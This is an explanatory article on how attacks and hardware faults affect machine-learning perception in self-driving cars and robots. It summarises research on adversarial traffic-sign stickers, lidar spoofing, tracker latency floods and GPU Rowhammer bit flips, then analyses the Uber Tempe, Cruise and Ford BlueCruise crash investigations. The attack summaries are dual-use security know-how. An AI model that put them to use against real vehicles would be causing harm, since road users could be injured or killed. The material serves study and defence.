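Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy gave this explanation in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2015). A real network has many layers and is not a plain sum, but it often behaves much like one for small changes to a given image. *TrackFlood* (Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues, 2026) compared calculated and random changes on street images. A detector found 7.5 objects per image normally, 7.3 or 7.7 with random noise of up to 8/255, and 10.5 with a calculated change of the same size. The comparison used only six images, so the figures are no more than an indication.

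To calculate the right change, an attacker needs white-box access, meaning a copy of the network's weights. Without the weights, she can try a transfer attack, in which she prepares the change on a different network and hopes that it also fools the target. This sometimes works because networks trained for the same task often make similar mistakes.

An attacker at the roadside can change only a small part of what a car's camera sees, but she can change that part a great deal, for instance with a sticker on a sign. The sticker has to work from different distances and angles and in different light.

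### Doctored signs and commercial cars

Printed attacks of this kind often succeed against academic networks. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested how well these attacks work on commercial cars. They rebuilt three published attacks that hide a sign from a network. On academic networks whose weights they knew, the attacks succeeded 60.5 to 98.7% of the time. The original papers reported an average success rate of 51.6% for transfer attacks.

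The group then drove four 2023 and 2024 models from best-selling US brands past doctored stop signs and 25 mph signs, with no inside knowledge of the cars. They prepared each attack on two public networks. This gave 30 combinations of attack, network, car and sign type, counting only the sign types each car could read, and the group ran each combination three times. The cars read the sign correctly every time in 28 combinations, and the attack succeeded every time in the other two, both with stop signs and the same car. The attack with the highest transfer rate, 89.8% in its original paper, fooled none of the cars.

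Part of the reason may be that many cars keep a detected sign in memory after it is out of view. The researchers showed a sign to a stationary car for one to three seconds, removed it, waited up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still treated the sign as present and dropped it only after passing the spot. Ordinary tracking software typically drops a lost object within three seconds.

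To hide a sign from a car with this memory, an attack must work at every moment when the car might register the sign. If it works with probability p at each of n independent moments, it hides the sign with probability pⁿ. For p = 0.9 and n = 10, that is 35%. A fake sign has to succeed only once, and the probability of that is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

Even a fake sign that works 10% of the time would get through in 65% of cases. Memory therefore protects a car against hidden signs but makes it more vulnerable to fake ones. The group did not test fake signs on the cars. The example exaggerates the effect because it treats the moments as independent, when a sticker that works at 20 metres probably also works at 19. But when Wang and colleagues took memory into account for published hiding attacks, some success rates fell from 50–90% to 6.6% or less, even with white-box access.

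However, the memory does not explain which cars resisted the attacks. The car that was fooled by two attacks has it, and the only car without it resisted all six attacks on stop signs. The cars' networks may be too different from the academic ones for most transfer attacks to work.

The test conditions probably favoured the cars. At 5 mph, the speed limit at the test site, a car takes 22 seconds to cover the last 50 metres before a sign. At 30 mph it takes under four, so it has fewer chances to register the sign. Three failures in a row are compatible with a true success rate of up to 63%, so the low overall rate is better supported than the result for any single car. The group estimates that its findings cover at least a third of the sign-reading systems sold in the US in 2023. That figure includes every car sold by five brands, although the group tested only four brands, with one model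 from each.

### Hiding an obstacle from a lidar

A lidar, the laser scanner on many driverless cars, measures distance by timing how long laser pulses take to return, which is about 133 nanoseconds for an object 20 metres away. *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2020) explains that the sensor accepts false pulses as genuine because they arrive through the same physical channel as genuine ones.

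In *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, Sato, Suzuki and colleagues aimed a laser from the roadside at the lidar of an approaching car, starting when the car was 110 metres away. They needed no access to the car, but they assumed a straight, flat road and a known sensor height. With the car driving at 60 km/h, the attack removed objects from the lidar data at least 96% of the time until the car was 20 metres away.

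They give 20 metres as the braking distance at this speed, so a car that first detects an obstacle 20 metres away must brake at once to avoid hitting it. In their Autoware vehicle, He and Shi measured an average delay of 0.52 seconds from sensor to plan. With that delay, the car would travel 8.7 metres before braking and hit the obstacle at about 40 km/h. An attack that lasts until the car is 20 metres from the obstacle is therefore enough to cause a crash, and a slower computer would increase the impact speed.

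Some newer lidars mark their pulses to distinguish them from those of other lidars. Manufacturers introduced this to prevent interference, but it also stops many attacks. Sato and colleagues developed a second version of their attack, which uses partial knowledge of the sensor's scan timing and still removed at least 96% of the measured points within a 20-degree window. More elaborate marking would need more laser power, which could harm people's eyes.

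The group also attacked a vehicle controlled by Autoware. The vehicle failed to detect an object the size of an SUV, and in one trial it crashed hard into a mock car. According to the project's website, *real av lidar attack* (2025), it was travelling at only 5 km/h, at night, on a private road. The fast trials show that obstacles disappear from the data, and the slow ones show that a vehicle controlled by driving software then crashes, but no trial tested such a vehicle at high speed.

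### Inputs that make the answer late

An attacker can also delay the network's answers while leaving them mostly intact. Removing duplicate bounding boxes takes longer when there are more boxes, so the first attacks of this kind made detectors produce many false ones. But most software limits the number of boxes it accepts, so *SlowTrack* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2023) targets the tracker, which runs next.

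A tracker keeps an object on its list for a while after the object disappears, in case it is only hidden, for example behind a lorry. False objects can therefore pile up even if the number in each image is within the permitted limit. If the software accepts 100 boxes per image and keeps lost objects for 30 images, the list can grow to 3,000 entries, and comparing each with 100 new boxes takes 300,000 comparisons per image.

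The attacker in SlowTrack knows the detector's weights but not the details of the tracker. The table shows the combined detection and tracking time on an RTX 2080 Ti, a desktop GPU. The normal times follow from the slowdown factors in the paper. The last column shows how far a car travels at 50 km/h in the time detection and tracking take under attack.

| Tracking system | Normal (ms) | Under attack (ms) | Distance (m) |
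|---|---|---|---|
| SORT | 21 | 1,082 | 15 |
| FairMOT | 44 | 1,731 | 24 |
| ByteTrack | 59 | 621 | 9 |
| BoT-SORT | 156 | 4,101 | 57 |

The group then added such delays to Apollo in a simulator. The two scenarios were a lane change by another car and a junction with stop signs. The simulated car crashed in 76 of 80 runs (95%) and never crashed without an attack. The paper's introduction gives 70%, which does not match its results. Two older attacks, which target only the detector, caused crashes in about 30% of runs.

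These crash rates are a rougher guide than the delays. With ByteTrack, a delay of about 0.6 seconds went with crashes in 80 to 90% of runs. An older attack on BoT-SORT caused a longer delay, about 2.5 seconds, but produced crashes in only 40 to 50% of runs, so something besides the length of the delay must have affected the crash rate. The researchers also entered the delays directly into the simulation, so the simulated car never processed a doctored image.

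*SlowPerception* (2024) tested the idea physically, using an ordinary projector to cast patterns into street scenes while a camera filmed them from a driver's position. Average perception time reached 2.5 seconds, with 1,918 objects on the tracker's list. This is stronger evidence than digitally altered images provide, although the video did not control a car.

Newer detectors no longer remove duplicate boxes in a separate step. In TrackFlood, Gu and colleagues tested three such detectors on a Jetson AGX Orin, adding a fixed pattern, one per detector, to every image. The detectors' processing time never changed by more than about 1%, so the delay came entirely from the tracker.

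Changes of up to 8/255, too faint for people to notice, increased the total time with ByteTrack by 9 to 47%, depending on the detector, but every result still met the 33-millisecond deadline. When the changes were four times as large, ByteTrack took 6.9 times as long with the most vulnerable detector and missed 62% of its deadlines. Two other trackers took more than 13 times as long and missed every deadline.

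This attack requires altering the digital image between the camera and the network, and someone with that much access to a car's computer probably has simpler ways to cause a crash. Whether the faint version causes a missed deadline depends on how much time the pipeline has to spare. With a 47% slowdown, a pipeline that normally takes 12 milliseconds would take about 18 and still finish on time, while one that normally takes 25 would take about 37 and miss its deadline.

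Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026) also argue in their survey, *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses*, that whether a slower network endangers the machine depends on how much spare time there is, what limits already exist, whether delays build up from one image to the next, and what the system does with a late result. They add that these attacks can leave the detections correct, so a monitor that checks only accuracy may miss them. The resulting timing failure has a malicious cause.

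The obvious defence is to limit the amount of work. The survey distinguishes a limit on what enters a compute-intensive stage from a limit on what leaves it. A tracker that reports only its 50 best objects saves little time if it has already compared thousands. TrackFlood tested a limit on the detections that enter the tracker, which largely restored normal timing but also discarded many genuine detections. An attacker who knows about the limit could try to give false objects higher scores than real ones, so that the tracker finishes on time but misses real objects such as pedestrians.

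### Flipping bits on purpose

A network's weights are stored in memory, which holds each bit as a small electric charge. Repeatedly reading one row of memory cells at high speed can make charge leak from neighbouring rows until a bit there changes. Researchers had studied this effect, called Rowhammer, in CPU memory for about a decade before *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) demonstrated it on a discrete GPU.

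The researchers used an NVIDIA RTX A6000, the type of GPU that the Wisconsin group had in its laboratory and van. They ran the attack with error correction switched off, as it is by default on many systems. The attacker needs to run a program on the same GPU as the victim, with ordinary user rights. This is realistic in a data centre where customers take turns on one GPU.

The researchers could flip only eight bits in the four sections of memory they tested. They used four of these to attack five well-known image classifiers, whose weights are 16-bit numbers. Each weight has a sign, an exponent that sets its size and a fraction that sets its exact value. Two of the flips hit the highest bit of the exponent, which multiplies a typical small weight by 65,536 and turns 0.01 into about 655. Changing one weight this way cut the accuracy of every classifier to about 0.1% or less, in one case from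 80% to 0.02%. The other two flips hit the fraction, which can change a weight by at most about 6%, and accuracy changed by no more than a tenth of a percentage point.

The researchers could not choose which weight the flip would hit, so they tried up to 50 positions per classifier. On average, eight attempts were enough to destroy nearly all of a classifier's accuracy.

The usual protection is error-correcting memory, which stores extra check bits. The version on these GPUs corrects one wrong bit in a block and detects two, but if three are wrong, it may change the block to another wrong value. Lin and colleagues concluded in 2025 that error correction would stop their attack but slow machine learning by 3 to 10%.

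A year later, the Toronto group showed that error correction does not stop a stronger attack. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) flipped about 114,000 bits per gigabyte on an A6000, compared with 16 in the first study. With so many flips, two sometimes fall in the same block. About once an hour, even with error correction on, the attack produced an error that the hardware could not repair, and the GPU was unusable until somebody reset it. The group also used such errors to gain full control of the GPU's host computer.

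In a driverless car, this kind of protection stops the GPU when the network would otherwise give wrong answers that nobody notices. The stop at least triggers an alarm, but even a restart of a few seconds is far longer than any deadline in traffic.

It is unclear how much of this applies to production vehicles. Lin and colleagues found bit flips on four models from one generation of workstation GPUs, but none on the newer GPUs or other types of memory that they tried. Embedded boards such as the Jetson series use LPDDR, a type of memory in which researchers have flipped bits on mobile phones. But a car's computer, unlike a cloud server, is not rented out to other users, so an attacker would first have to get a program onto it.

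### Why most random flips do nothing

Cosmic radiation and ageing circuits also flip bits, but the flipped bit is not necessarily the most damaging one. A common format stores each weight in 32 bits: one for the sign, eight for the exponent and 23 for the fraction. The exponent field contains the true exponent plus 127, so for 0.5, which is 2⁻¹, it contains 126, or 01111110 in binary. The table shows how flipping one bit changes a weight of 0.5.

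| Bit that flips | New value |
|---|---|
| Sign | −0.5 |
| Highest exponent bit | 1.7 × 10³⁸ |
| Second-highest exponent bit | 2.7 × 10⁻²⁰ |
| Lowest exponent bit | 1.0 |
| Highest fraction bit | 0.75 |
| Lowest fraction bit | 0.50000006 |

If the highest exponent bit flips, the exponent field changes from 126 to 254 and the weight changes from 2⁻¹ to 2¹²⁷. This is the only one of the 32 bits whose flip makes the weight enormous. Flipping any of the next six bits makes the weight smaller, and flipping any of the 23 fraction bits changes it by at most half. A network with ten million weights rarely depends on any single one, so it can usually tolerate a weight that drops to zero or grows by half.

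Many networks now store each weight as an 8-bit integer between −128 and 127, which counts small steps. If a step is 1/128, a weight of 0.5 is stored as 64. The worst bit flip changes this to −64, so the weight becomes −0.5. No flip can produce a number like 10³⁸. A manufacturer that chooses this format to save memory and time also limits the damage from a single fault.

The network's structure keeps many of the remaining errors from affecting its output. Its neurons turn every negative value into zero, so an error that makes a negative value slightly more negative disappears. Some layers pass on only the largest of several values. The final label changes only if another class gets the highest score. If "pedestrian" has a score of 9 and "lamp post" a score of 3, an error of 1 does not change the label.

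The effect of an error also depends on how long it lasts. A fault in an intermediate result is gone by the next image, a thirtieth of a second later, and a tracker can compensate for the brief error. A weight with a flipped bit stays wrong until the computer reloads the network, so it can affect every image for the rest of the journey.

In fault-injection tests, researchers flip bits in a simulation or a running program and record the effect. Li, Hari and colleagues did this for a range of networks and number formats in *Understanding Error Propagation in Deep Learning Neural Network (DNN) Accelerators and Applications* (2017). They found that how harmful a flip is depends on the format, the size of the values and the layer. In formats with an exponent, the harmful flips were mostly in the exponent's high bits, which agrees with the table and with the GPUHammer results.

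Radiation tests are closer to reality, because a neutron beam hits a working chip and delivers years of natural exposure within hours. In *Analyzing and Increasing the Reliability of Convolutional Neural Networks on GPUs* (2019), Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues exposed three generations of NVIDIA GPUs while the chips ran object detectors. Error-correcting memory greatly reduced the number of wrong results, but not the number serious enough to affect safety.

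The memory protects numbers only while they are stored. If a fault hits the circuits that do the arithmetic, the memory stores the wrong result, and in these tests a single fault often spread to many parallel calculations. The many harmless flips in weights therefore don't show that a GPU needs no other protection. A simple check can catch the most extreme errors. For example, if no intermediate result exceeded 50 in testing, the software can reject a value of 10³⁸.

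### Flaws in the ordinary software

An attacker who finds a flaw in the software around a neural network does not need to attack the network itself. *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (2025) examines the Unitree G1, a two-legged robot on general sale. The investigators took it apart, analysed its files and programs, and observed its network traffic. They found elaborate protection, including two layers of encryption, but also critical vulnerabilities.

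In *Cybersecurity AI*, Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre (2025) report that one of the robot's two encryption layers is static and the other follows a predictable pattern. They also found that the robot sends sensor and program data to outside servers every 300 seconds without notifying its operator. They nonetheless call its security architecture the most mature they have seen in a commercial robot. Mayoral-Vilches works for Alias Robotics, which sells robot security and so has an interest in such findings.

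In September 2025, Makris and Finisterre also disclosed a flaw that an attacker could exploit without knowledge of any neural network. It was in the Bluetooth connection that owners of several Unitree models, including the G1, use to set up the robot's Wi-Fi. IEEE Spectrum reported that an attacker within radio range could take complete control of a robot, and that an infected robot could pass the attack on to others nearby.

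In April 2025, PyTorch's developers disclosed a critical flaw in the machine learning library, CVE-2025-32434. A PyTorch model file can contain code as well as weights, so the loading function has a safe mode meant to accept only weights. In versions up to 2.5.1, an attacker could bypass this mode and run code on the computer of anyone who loaded a malicious file. Version 2.6 fixed the flaw.

Many embedded products do not load PyTorch files while in use, because developers first convert the network for a smaller runtime. For these products, the flaw mainly endangers the developers' computers. But an attacker who controls one can change the network before it goes into an official update, and the change reaches every machine that installs the update.

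Judging by these cases, an ordinary software flaw, once found, is usually easier to exploit than a weakness in a machine learning model. The Bluetooth attack worked on several models and gave full control. In the traffic-sign study, 28 of the 30 combinations had no effect, and the other two hid one type of sign from one car. Cars had exploitable software flaws before they used neural networks for driving. In 2015, Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek took control of a Jeep Cherokee over its mobile data connection, and Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles.

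However, finding a software flaw may take months of expert work, while anyone can put up a poster that somebody else has designed. Software flaws are also easier to repair. A manufacturer can fix one with an update, as PyTorch's developers did, or contain a break-in with a hypervisor, but nobody knows how to retrain a network so that no sticker can fool it. A roadside attack also leaves no trace in the car's software, so it is hard to find in crash records.

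### Defences and attacks that adapt to them

Combining several sensors makes attacks harder, because an attack that works on the lidar may not work on the camera. *SoK* (2025), an analysis of sensor attacks on self-driving vehicles, traces how an error spreads from the sensor to the car's movement. In several of the cases it traces, a lidar attack leads to a collision only if the software relies on the lidar more than on the other sensors.

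Software that combines two sensors needs a rule for when they disagree. If the car brakes for anything that either sensor reports, an attacker can stop it by faking an object in one of them, but if both must agree, the attacker can hide a real object by fooling just one. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) uses mirrors to exploit this problem, since they can make a lidar report an object where the camera shows none. Defences that treat every disagreement as an attack assume that disagreements are otherwise rare, which may not be true on a street with shop windows and polished cars.

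An attacker can also fool the camera and lidar together. *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2021) describes 3D-printed objects whose shape misleads both sensors' networks. The reported success rates were above 90%, but the researchers had white-box access to the networks. Fusion thus increases the knowledge an attacker needs, which improves security if the manufacturer keeps its networks secret.

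Tracking objects over time filters out brief errors, and the cars that stored signs in memory apply the same idea for longer. But a fake sign that appears once also stays in memory, and SlowTrack works because the tracker keeps objects that are no longer detected. A developer can limit the delay SlowTrack causes by having the tracker drop these objects sooner, but the car then loses track of a cyclist sooner when a van blocks the view.

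When the computer starts, secure boot checks a digital signature on each program and blocks anything the manufacturer has not signed. If the signature also covers the weights, an attacker cannot replace the network on the disk without being detected. The check does not help if the attacker changed the network before the manufacturer signed it, or if the signed software contains a flaw the attacker can exploit later. It also misses bits that flip in the weights after startup. To catch those, the computer must check its weights again while driving, which takes time and memory bandwidth away from the network.

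## Accident investigations

Accident investigators have to infer the cause of an accident from whatever the machine recorded, unlike researchers in an attack or fault experiment, who choose the cause and measure its effect.

Recorded data sometimes conflicts with a driver's account. In June 2026, a Tesla sped down a residential street in Katy, Texas, at more than 70 mph, hit a house and killed a 76-year-old woman inside. The driver told police that the self-driving software was on. *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* (Condon, 2026) reports that the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, found that the driver had overridden the software by pressing the accelerator hard. The pedal data cannot show why he pressed it.

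An investigation also cannot show how often such an accident happens. Before the death in Tempe, Arizona, described below, Uber's test cars had driven the same route about 50,000 times. If every trip covered the full 11.2-mile loop, they drove 560,000 miles with one death. Because this estimate rests on a single death, the true rate could be anywhere from one death in 100,000 miles to one in 22 million. This range is probably too pessimistic, because nobody would be counting the miles on this route if the accident had happened elsewhere or not at all.

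### Tempe, March 2018

The test car was a Volvo XC90 to which Uber had added a lidar, radars, cameras and its own driving software. A paid operator sat in the driver's seat to take over if necessary. At 9:58 pm on 18 March 2018, a 49-year-old woman was pushing a bicycle across the road where there was no crossing. The car hit her at 39 mph, and she died at the scene.

The first three columns of the table follow the timeline in the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The last column gives the deceleration the car needed to stop in time, v²/2d, calculated from the speed v and remaining distance d in that report.

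| Seconds before impact | Software's label for the woman | Predicted path | Braking needed to stop (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | 1.8 |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary | 2.0 |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | 2.5 |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | 2.7 |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Stationary and next lane by turns | 2.8 to 3.8 |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | 4.0 |
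| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | 4.1 |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | 6.8 |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | 8.4 |

When the radar first detected the woman, the car could have stopped by braking as a driver would for a red light. The software planned to steer around her 1.5 seconds before impact, but 0.3 seconds later there was no longer room, and stopping required more than 7 m/s², the hardest braking Uber allowed.

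The software detected the woman throughout but never labelled her a pedestrian. The NTSB does not identify which parts of the software Uber had trained on data, but a learned component almost certainly labelled objects, as in other driving software of the time. A wrong label need not have been fatal, because a car should brake for a bicycle too, but it mattered here because of how the rest of the software used it.

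### The rules behind the labels

The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a technical supplement, describes software steps that look like rules written by engineers. Whenever an object's label changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions to predict its path. Speed cannot be calculated from a single position, so the software usually treated the woman as stationary after each label change.

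If the label stayed the same, the software applied a second rule, which gave each vehicle or bicycle in a lane the goal of travelling along that lane. It therefore repeatedly predicted that the woman would continue in the lane next to the car, although she was walking across it. The software gave unknown objects no goal and ignored them unless they were directly in the car's path.

The software also assigned no goal to pedestrians outside crossings, but it could predict the path of a person crossing mid-block from their measured speed if it kept recognising them as a pedestrian. This description is hard to reconcile with the main report, which attributes the missing pedestrian label to the lack of a crossing.

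Uber defined an emergency as a situation that needed braking harder than 7 m/s² or a change in braking faster than 5 m/s³. In an emergency, the software withheld braking for one second while it checked the hazard, and it did not alert the operator. Uber had introduced this delay because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently. If the permitted braking could not prevent a collision after that second, the software only sounded an alarm and planned a gentle slowdown. In Tempe, the alarm sounded 0.2 seconds before impact.

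The recorded speeds allow a rough estimate of the effect of this one-second delay. The car was about 22 metres from the woman when the delay began. If it had immediately braked at 7 m/s², it would have hit her at about 17 mph. But Uber's limits allowed braking to increase by only 5 m/s³, so it would have taken 1.4 seconds to reach 7 m/s², and only 1.2 seconds remained before impact. Under these limits, the car would still have hit her at 31 to 35 mph without the delay.

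That reduction could still have saved her life. Brian Tefft of the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety estimated in 2011 that a pedestrian's average risk of death is 25% when struck at 32 mph and 50% at 42 mph. But the software lost far more time before the emergency, when it discarded its record of her movement each time it relabelled her.

### The disabled brakes and the operator

The Volvo's factory-installed emergency braking could detect pedestrians and cyclists, but by design it switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. This was because Volvo's and Uber's radars used the same frequencies, and the brake module could not prioritize between two braking commands.

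Volvo simulated 20 versions of the accident with its system switched on. The car avoided the woman in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, and Volvo rated the pedestrian function only up to 43 mph, almost exactly the test car's speed in the last second and a half before the crash. A track test by Thatcham Research, a British vehicle safety organisation, is better evidence. It used the same car model and speed, with a moving dummy and bicycle, and the car either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably.

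The operator told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash. The tablet's data showed no such activity, and her phone account had been streaming a television show throughout the trip. She looked down six seconds before impact and up again about one second before. The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and react in time to prevent the crash.

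Uber had also weakened this safeguard. About five months earlier, it had reduced the crew from two operators to one. Cameras faced the operators, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings. In the few checks they made, they had already caught 18 operators breaking the phone rules. Uber had no safety division, and its head of operations also served as safety manager, with no experience in safety.

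The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision among the contributing factors. It also cited research showing that people monitor automation less carefully when it rarely fails. The operator had completed this route 73 times in self-driving mode.

### San Francisco, October 2023

In San Francisco on 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi had no operator on board, so operator inattention could not explain what followed.

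The main evidence comes from two investigations that Cruise paid for. The law firm Quinn Emanuel examined the company's conduct, and the engineering firm Exponent looked for the technical causes. Koopman (2024), a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, analysed both reports and notes that the published version of Exponent's report is redacted. The public account is therefore less complete and less independent than the one for Tempe.

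Exponent found that the taxi had detected, classified and tracked the pedestrian accurately before the other car hit her, according to the IoT M2M Council's *Accident report slams Cruise leadership*. The taxi then struck her at 18.6 mph, as Smart Cities Dive reports. It stopped briefly with her underneath.

Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* lists errors at this point in the taxi's model of where the woman was, which part of the car had hit her and where the car itself was. The software classified the accident as a side impact, although the front of the car had hit her. The taxi therefore pulled over instead of staying where it was, and dragged her about 20 feet. California's Department of Motor Vehicles put its top speed as it pulled over at 7 mph.

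Pulling over makes sense after another car has scraped the side of a taxi, because a car stopped in a traffic lane can cause a second accident, but it is dangerous when someone may be under the taxi. Exponent found that the woman's feet and lower legs stayed visible to one side camera, but the software did not keep track of them. People pinned under cars are presumably rare in training data, so the tracking failure may have been an ordinary case of distribution shift.

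The public accounts do not show which of these parts Cruise had trained. Learned components probably tracked people, and a rule most likely decided whether the car pulled over or stayed put. Cruise had reason to prefer a rule that cleared the lane, because people had complained about its stranded taxis almost from the start of service.

If the taxi gained speed evenly from a standstill to 7 mph, it took about four seconds to cover 20 feet. That is more than 100 camera frames at 30 frames per second, so a slow network is an unlikely explanation. The software had time to produce many correct outputs but kept acting on the wrong description of the collision.

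Quinn Emanuel blamed what Cruise told the authorities after the accident on poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, among other failings, as quoted in CarExpert's *GM's driverless car division admits failings after pedestrian collision*. Cruise acknowledged that the state suspended its driverless permits partly because it had not disclosed the dragging at a meeting the next morning. The chief executive resigned, nine executives lost their jobs and Cruise laid off 24% of its staff, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). Cruise's conduct after the accident cannot have caused the woman's injuries, and it is only indirect evidence of how carefully the company designed the pull-over rule.

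The investigation also could not establish how often such collisions happen. Cruise itself estimated in its recall filing that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles, a tenfold range.

### San Antonio and Philadelphia, 2024

Ford's BlueCruise steers, accelerates and brakes on motorways while the driver's hands are off the wheel, but the driver must still watch the road. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) covers two crashes in which a Mustang Mach-E with BlueCruise on hit stationary cars at night. Neither the driver nor the system braked or steered before impact in either crash.

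A Ford hit a Honda at 74.7 mph in San Antonio, Texas, on 24 February 2024, killing the Honda's driver. The car ahead of the Ford had changed lanes moments earlier to avoid the Honda. Another driver told investigators that the Honda's tail lights and hazard lights were off, according to WTOP News' *Systems that allow drivers to take their hands off the wheel* (2026). A picture in the NTSB report shows one hazard light lit after the crash, so the witness may have been wrong.

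Eight days later in Philadelphia, the Ford was travelling at 72.4 mph through roadworks with a 45 mph limit. As in the earlier crash, the car ahead had just swerved out of the way. The Ford hit a stationary car and pushed it into another, killing the drivers of both. Braking at 8 m/s², a car needs about 65 metres to stop from 72.4 mph but only 25 metres from 45 mph. The NTSB concluded that if the Ford had been travelling at the speed limit, its safety systems would have been more likely to warn the driver earlier or make the crash less severe.

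### What the Fords could not detect or prevent

The NTSB judged that Ford's collision-avoidance systems at the time probably could not handle the combination of a stationary car, motorway speed and darkness. Ford pointed out that the investigation had found "no quality defects or equipment failures" (Skores, 2026, *NTSB says ‘automation overreliance’ contributed to fatal SUV crashes in 2024*). Both statements can be true because they describe a functional insufficiency rather than a defect.

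Designers often set this kind of limit to avoid false alarms. A car's radar constantly receives echoes from bridges, signs and parked vehicles. Braking for every one of them at 75 mph would cause rear-end collisions, so designers often make the system ignore echoes from stationary objects unless a camera confirms an obstacle. Uber's one-second delay was also meant to prevent braking for false alarms.

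Ford relied on the driver to make up for this weakness and used a camera to check that the driver was watching the road. In San Antonio, the driver looked repeatedly at the car's central screen. A short glance at the road reset the timer for the distraction alert. If the alert sounded after five seconds of looking away (a hypothetical figure), a driver who repeatedly looked down for four seconds and up for half a second would watch the road only 11% of the time and never hear it. The rule for triggering the alert would fail in this case even if the camera measured every glance correctly.

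In Philadelphia, the monitoring system could not tell whether a driver was looking at the road or at a phone held in front of it. The NTSB found that the driver could therefore have used her phone without triggering an alert. She was also drunk, and cannabis may have added to the effect. In its statement of probable cause, the agency also criticised Ford for letting the car go so far above the speed limit with BlueCruise on.

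Missy Cummings, a professor of engineering at George Mason University, told the Associated Press that people who take their hands off the wheel will probably take their minds off driving too. The two crashes are consistent with this, but they don't show how many drivers behave this way. Dnistran reports in *Ford’s BlueCruise Driving Assist System Hits 1 Billion Hands-Free Miles* that Ford's customers have driven one billion miles hands-free. Three deaths in a billion miles would be 0.3 per 100 million miles, well below the American average of 1.09 that Kalra and Paddock used.

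Comparing the three deaths with the miles driven does not reliably measure BlueCruise's safety. The deaths come only from crashes the NTSB chose to investigate, and the miles come from motorways, which have fewer deaths per mile than other roads. The NTSB also found that Ford's data links did not report direct signs of a crash, such as an airbag going off, and that federal crash data for these systems are probably incomplete. There may be other fatal crashes that nobody has connected with BlueCruise.

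### Did perception fail first?

| Accident | Error in perception | What the design did | Human backup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tempe | Changing labels for a detected person | Discarded her movement and delayed braking | Operator watching a phone |
| San Francisco | Lost the woman and misjudged the impact | Pulled over | Nobody in the car |
| San Antonio | No response to a stationary car | Let brief glances reset the alert | Driver looking at a screen |
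| Philadelphia | No response to stationary cars | Allowed 72 mph in a 45 mph zone | Drunk driver, probably using a phone |

In Tempe, the first error during the drive was in perception. In San Francisco, perception was accurate until the first collision and failed afterwards. In the Ford crashes, the drivers had stopped paying attention before the cars failed to respond. The companies' design decisions preceded all of these failures, but only because a company designs a car before anyone drives it. The order of events is therefore weak evidence of which failure mattered most.

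It is more useful to ask which single change would have prevented the harm. In Tempe, at least two would have, because the crash required failures in both design and perception. If the software had kept the woman's earlier positions, they would have shown her moving sideways towards the car's lane, however it labelled her. Consistently labelling her a pedestrian would also have been enough, because the existing rules would then have let the software predict her path.

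Uber later simulated the accident with newer software, which started braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided the woman. The new software both kept her earlier positions and labelled her correctly, so the simulation does not show how much each of the two causes contributed to the accident. Uber ran the simulation itself, on an accident its engineers had studied for months.

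In San Francisco, a rule that the car remain stopped after any collision would have prevented the dragging, but not the first impact, even with no improvement in perception. In the Ford crashes, better use of the sensor data would not have helped if the systems could not recognise the stationary cars in time. The remaining ways to avoid those crashes were lower speeds or drivers who were watching the road.

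None of the investigations reports a missed computing deadline or an attack, but this is weak evidence that no deadline was missed. Uber's software recorded no sensor or system failures, but the NTSB timeline lists labels and predicted paths in tenths of a second and omits how long each computation took, so a result that came 80 milliseconds late would not show up in it. The only delay the agency mentions, a communication delay, left it unclear whether the final slowdown began before the operator took the wheel. Even if every network finished on time, the wrong labels and the rules that used them delayed the recognition of danger by 4.4 seconds after the first detection.

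### Failures of management?

Many safety engineers would attribute these accidents to engineering management rather than machine learning. Perception software is known to make mistakes, so they would expect a competent company to design the rest of the machine to tolerate them. On this view, a changing object label is an ordinary fault, and the serious failure is the lack of any safeguard to keep it from causing a death.

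The Tempe crash supports much of this argument. Pedestrians regularly crossed the road away from crossings, and Uber trained its operators to expect this, but its software never assumed that a pedestrian away from a crossing intended to cross. Before testing resumed nine months later, Uber changed that rule, made the software keep each object's earlier positions, removed the braking delay and switched Volvo's emergency brakes back on, none of which required a breakthrough in machine learning.

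Koopman draws similar lessons from the San Francisco accident. He criticises letting the taxi move again before its system had correctly identified what had happened. Staying put would have blocked a lane, but that is a minor disruption when a person has just disappeared from view next to the car.

The argument is weaker where the bad rule was a response to poor perception, because management can then only trade missed hazards against false alarms, and reducing both requires better perception. Uber delayed emergency braking because its software detected hazards that did not exist. The company reported no increase in false hard braking after it removed the delay, but it was then testing at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop, which is little evidence that the software could have done without the delay at 45 mph.

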